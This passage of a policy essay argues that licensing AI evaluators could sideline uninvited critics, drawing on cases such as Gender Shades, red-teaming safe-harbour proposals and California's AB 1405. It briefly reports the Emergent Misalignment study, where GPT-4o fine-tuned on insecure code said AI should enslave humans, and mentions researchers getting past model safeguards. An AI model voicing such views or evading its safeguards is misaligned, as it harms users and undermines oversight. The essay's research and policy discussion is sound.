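The board could also require evaluators to spend a fixed share of each assessment on dangers outside the approved list, and protect them from discipline for an honest, reasoned warning that proved wrong. These rules would give the second evaluator in the example some defence. Power would probably expect the first requirement to become a formality, with evaluators adding an "Other risks" page to every report and writing that they had found none.

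## Would licensing exclude critics whom developers have not invited?

If licensed evaluators run only approved tests, they may miss problems that outside critics would find. These critics are researchers, journalists and campaigners who examine a system without the developer's invitation or payment. Licensing could make their work harder, even if nobody intended it to.

### What outside critics have found

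*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft, tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misjudged at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. None of the companies had commissioned the study, but all three soon released more accurate versions. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji later tested Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, it misjudged 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. This suggests that bad publicity prompted much of the improvement at the other three companies.

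The US standards agency NIST had tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, according to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022). When it measured them in 2019, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, using a retraining service that OpenAI sold to its customers. The retrained model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers came across the effect while studying something else. OpenAI's own researchers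 later reproduced it and looked for its cause.

Critics can also reach people an invited evaluator might never meet. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes how a Spanish non-profit telephoned women after an algorithm had assessed their risk of gender-based violence. The assessment determined how much help the women got from the police and courts.

But outsiders usually see only what a company has released, which rarely shows whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result, as Brundage and colleagues note. Critics therefore cannot replace evaluators who have inside access, and tend to report their findings after a release.

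### A ban on unlicensed work

A licence can weaken critics most directly by making their work illegal. In 2013 a red-light camera in Beaverton, Oregon, caught Mats Järlström's wife. Järlström, who had a Swedish engineering degree but no Oregon licence, found that the usual formula for timing yellow lights did not account for drivers who slow down to turn. After he took his criticism to officials and the press, the state's engineering board fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence. The board later admitted that it had violated his right to free speech. In 2020 the transport engineers' professional body revised its guidance to allow for turning drivers.

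California's AB 1405 appears not to cover most critics of AI. Its compulsory register applies only to audits of the systems and controls a company needs to comply with state law, and the final text on CalMatters defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system or model "on behalf of a third party". The table applies these criteria to four examples.

| Work | Must the person register? |
|---|---|
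| A consultancy checks, for a developer, whether the developer follows its published safety framework | Yes |
| A non-profit makes the same check for an investor | Probably |
| A researcher gets past a released model's safeguards and publishes the result | Probably not |
| A newspaper uses leaked documents to report that a developer broke its framework | Probably not |

The last two answers are uncertain. The ban covers any "person" who conducts a covered audit, and the definition of the audit does not repeat the words about a third party. Read in isolation, the ban could apply to the newspaper, although the First Amendment would probably protect the article. The law also requires a registered auditor to give the audited company a report, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking of paid work for a client. The answer for the researcher depends on whether a safeguard counts as a system that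 the developer needs to comply with state law.

The draft that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in July 2025 was clearer, because it covered only audits required by statute, and no statute requires a critic's work. The agency that runs the register can write regulations, so it could still specify that the law does not cover unpaid research and journalism.

### Access and protection for licence holders only

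A critic who may legally test a model still needs an account, which the developer can close. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Midjourney suspended one of them, the film artist and co-author Reid Southen, after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films. Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors also report, from conversations with colleagues, that researchers sometimes choose milder attacks to avoid trouble, and that knowing people at OpenAI seemed to help applicants to its research programmes. These are impressions from people with a stake in the matter, but a company has an obvious reason to prefer friendly researchers.

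Critics may also face legal threats. Raji and colleagues recount that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but a lawyer at the security company HackerOne told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all research on AI (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). The US Copyright Office has suggested that some common testing techniques may not break the law against bypassing digital locks, but it granted no exemption, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

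Brundage and colleagues would protect good-faith researchers as well as auditors, rather than solving these problems only for licence holders, as lawmakers might be tempted to do. They would also let people without accreditation join audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. But they would make protection conditional on following established best practices, which could come from the same body that oversees auditors. Rules against stealing data or misusing confidential information are sensible, but a rule that required approved methods would leave critics who devise new ones unprotected.

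### Losing the argument before it starts

Even with an account and legal protection, an unlicensed critic could lose credibility. A developer could answer a damaging report by pointing out that its author had no licence, and a busy official might not examine the report any further. AB 1405 could have a mild version of this effect because it requires auditors to print their registration numbers on advertisements for covered audits. Some readers will take the number as a sign of quality, although no one has tested the auditor.

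At present, critics can earn a reputation by publishing their work. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, asked people in the field to name the best AI auditors. Everyone named by more than one person had published at least one audit that others could check. A journalist who audits algorithms told them that their organisation sends its data and code to the company under examination, which has a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

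A licence could help some critics, since a reporter who cannot judge a technical claim might trust a licensed critic more readily than an unknown one. But critics would have to satisfy the licensing board to get a licence, and a board dominated by established evaluators might have little sympathy for people who attack established evaluations.

### Accrediting the outsiders

Raji and colleagues want to bring critics into the system. They compared thirteen existing audit schemes, covering subjects from children's toys to nursing homes. In all six schemes where the audited company chose and paid a third-party auditor, the auditor had to be accredited. Every scheme also gave auditors some confidential information, which outside critics of AI rarely get.

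They therefore recommend accreditation for AI auditors, preferably through a professional organisation instead of a state licence. They argue that licensing tends to reduce the number of practitioners, with mixed evidence that it improves quality. They would open certification to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics, because academics may favour questions that are new to scholarship over those that matter to the public. An oversight board would vet auditors for access to companies' systems, and professional standards would help decide when auditors were immune from lawsuits. Auditors could lose their credentials for serious violations, such as selling a company's information to a competitor.

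This would be much better for critics than a closed profession, but it would not suit all of them. A journalist who accepted confidential access might be unable to publish the most important discovery. Many would reasonably refuse those terms, so basic legal protection should not depend on accreditation.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed people in the field and found little enthusiasm for accreditation. They contacted 189 organisations and received 152 responses, including 56 from people who had personally taken part in an AI audit. Of those surveyed, 95 per cent wanted the law to require audits and 82 per cent wanted it to require some disclosure of the results. But when respondents ranked thirteen possible regulations by priority, 75 put accreditation of auditors last.

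Accreditation's last place on a list of thirteen does not show that respondents opposed it. Many respondents were researchers or advocates who might have struggled to get accredited, and the survey predates ChatGPT. Accreditation may also have seemed a distraction because it would not have given auditors any power over the companies they audited. Among the auditors, 80 per cent had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65 per cent said the companies would not commit to fixing problems by a set time.

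Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommended formal evaluation of auditors, and possibly accreditation, because many auditors worried about careless work by their peers. But they warned that these measures must not exclude independent researchers, civil society groups, investigative journalists or community organisations. Raji and Buolamwini have done this kind of outside work themselves, so they have experience of the problem and a stake in whether outsiders are excluded.

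### When everyone has the same training

An entrance standard could also narrow what evaluators think to look for. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. An exam written by the large accounting firms would probably emphasise documented controls, while one written by frontier safety researchers might emphasise catastrophic risks and neglect discrimination.

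The content of a licensing exam would depend on which auditors were consulted. In the 2022 survey, nearly four in five auditors checked the quality of training data, but fewer than 40 per cent tested how well a system withstood deliberate attacks. An exam based on their practice might have left out red-teaming, which evaluators of frontier models now consider basic. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm auditing firm, feared that the law would fix the definition of an audit and that "it'll be too narrow".

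A simple model shows why this matters even if training makes every evaluator better. Let s be the chance that a danger is of a kind that the shared training ignores, so that every licensed evaluator misses it. Let m be the chance that a licensed evaluator misses any other danger. If their mistakes on those other dangers are independent, the chance that all n evaluators miss a danger is

s + (1 − s)mⁿ.

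Suppose five evaluators with different backgrounds each miss 50 per cent of dangers, independently of one another. Only about 3 per cent of dangers will escape all five. Now suppose a licence gives them shared training that omits 30 per cent of dangers but lets each evaluator catch 90 per cent of the rest. Each now misses only 37 per cent of dangers, but about 30 per cent escape all five, and a sixth licensed evaluator would hardly help. Adding an outside critic who misses 70 per cent of dangers, whatever their kind, would reduce the share that escapes everyone to 21 per cent.

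Today's evaluators do not make independent mistakes, so the example makes the present look better than it is. Bak-Coleman found the same names and the same philanthropic money behind many of their organisations. Common training can also remove disagreement that comes from error. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. They also cite a trial in which training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. A board should standardise how evaluators record and repeat a test, but leave them free to decide what else to test.

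### Who is already missing

Some people have little say in AI evaluation even where no licence is required. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. They distinguish authority over the design of a test from control of the computing power, data, funding and model access needed to run it. African researchers who had only authority over design achieved partial independence at most.

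Kenya, the network's only African member, annotated answers in Kiswahili for one joint test. For the next test, in 2025, its researchers also created tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. The published records do not show Kenya running a model in either test, and the institutes leading the 2025 test scored the Kenyan tasks with their own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best able to notice its errors had less control over the scoring than the other participants.

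Poverty does not fully explain this division of work, because the records show no model runs by Canada either. Either country may have chosen its role, and official reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work.

Adan and colleagues point out that most minimum standards for independent evaluation, including the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, were written by organisations that already had the resources to meet them. Of the eight evaluations they examined that involved an African evaluator, none documented all of AEF-1's conditions for the African participants. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would pass. A licensing board that adopted such a standard for entry could exclude people for lacking resources that developers or richer institutes control. The board could avoid some of these exclusions by helping applicants get model access and computing power,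 and by letting them qualify in one language or type of risk.

### Reserving only the compulsory audits

A legislature could license evaluators without restricting critics. The law could require a licence only for signing mandatory audits and leave all other testing and criticism open to anyone. Financial auditing works roughly like this. Only a licensed auditor can sign a public company's audit report, but anyone can study the published accounts and call them false. Dyck and colleagues traced a set of corporate frauds and found that journalists had exposed as large a share of them as auditors had.

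Critics would also need the protection that Longpre and colleagues propose. Under their legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules on privacy, avoiding harm and disclosing flaws. Under their technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. The protection is meant to hold even when the research exposes the company to criticism, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

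One objection to protecting uninvited researchers is that a criminal could claim to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet people in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal to researchers whose accounts they suspend. Vetting would protect researchers before they start, but it would create another gatekeeper. Critics without an institutional affiliation could use an appeal, though it might come too late to save a project.

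These protections are still mostly voluntary. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven leading developers in 2024 and found that none offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. In January 2026, HackerOne launched a common framework, as SiliconANGLE reported in *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, but a company that dislikes criticism can decline to adopt it. A licensing law could require every frontier developer to offer similar protection.

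Legal protection for outside testers would also help the licensing board, which might otherwise hear mostly from developers complaining about harsh evaluators. If a licensed evaluator vouched for a safeguard and an outsider got past it within a week, the outsider could send the board evidence that the evaluator had been careless or lenient. The board would still have to decide whether a competent evaluator should have found the flaw. Audit reports would need to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and the law would have to let anyone file a complaint. Even with legal protection, outsiders could not provide this check on models that a developer keeps for its own staff.
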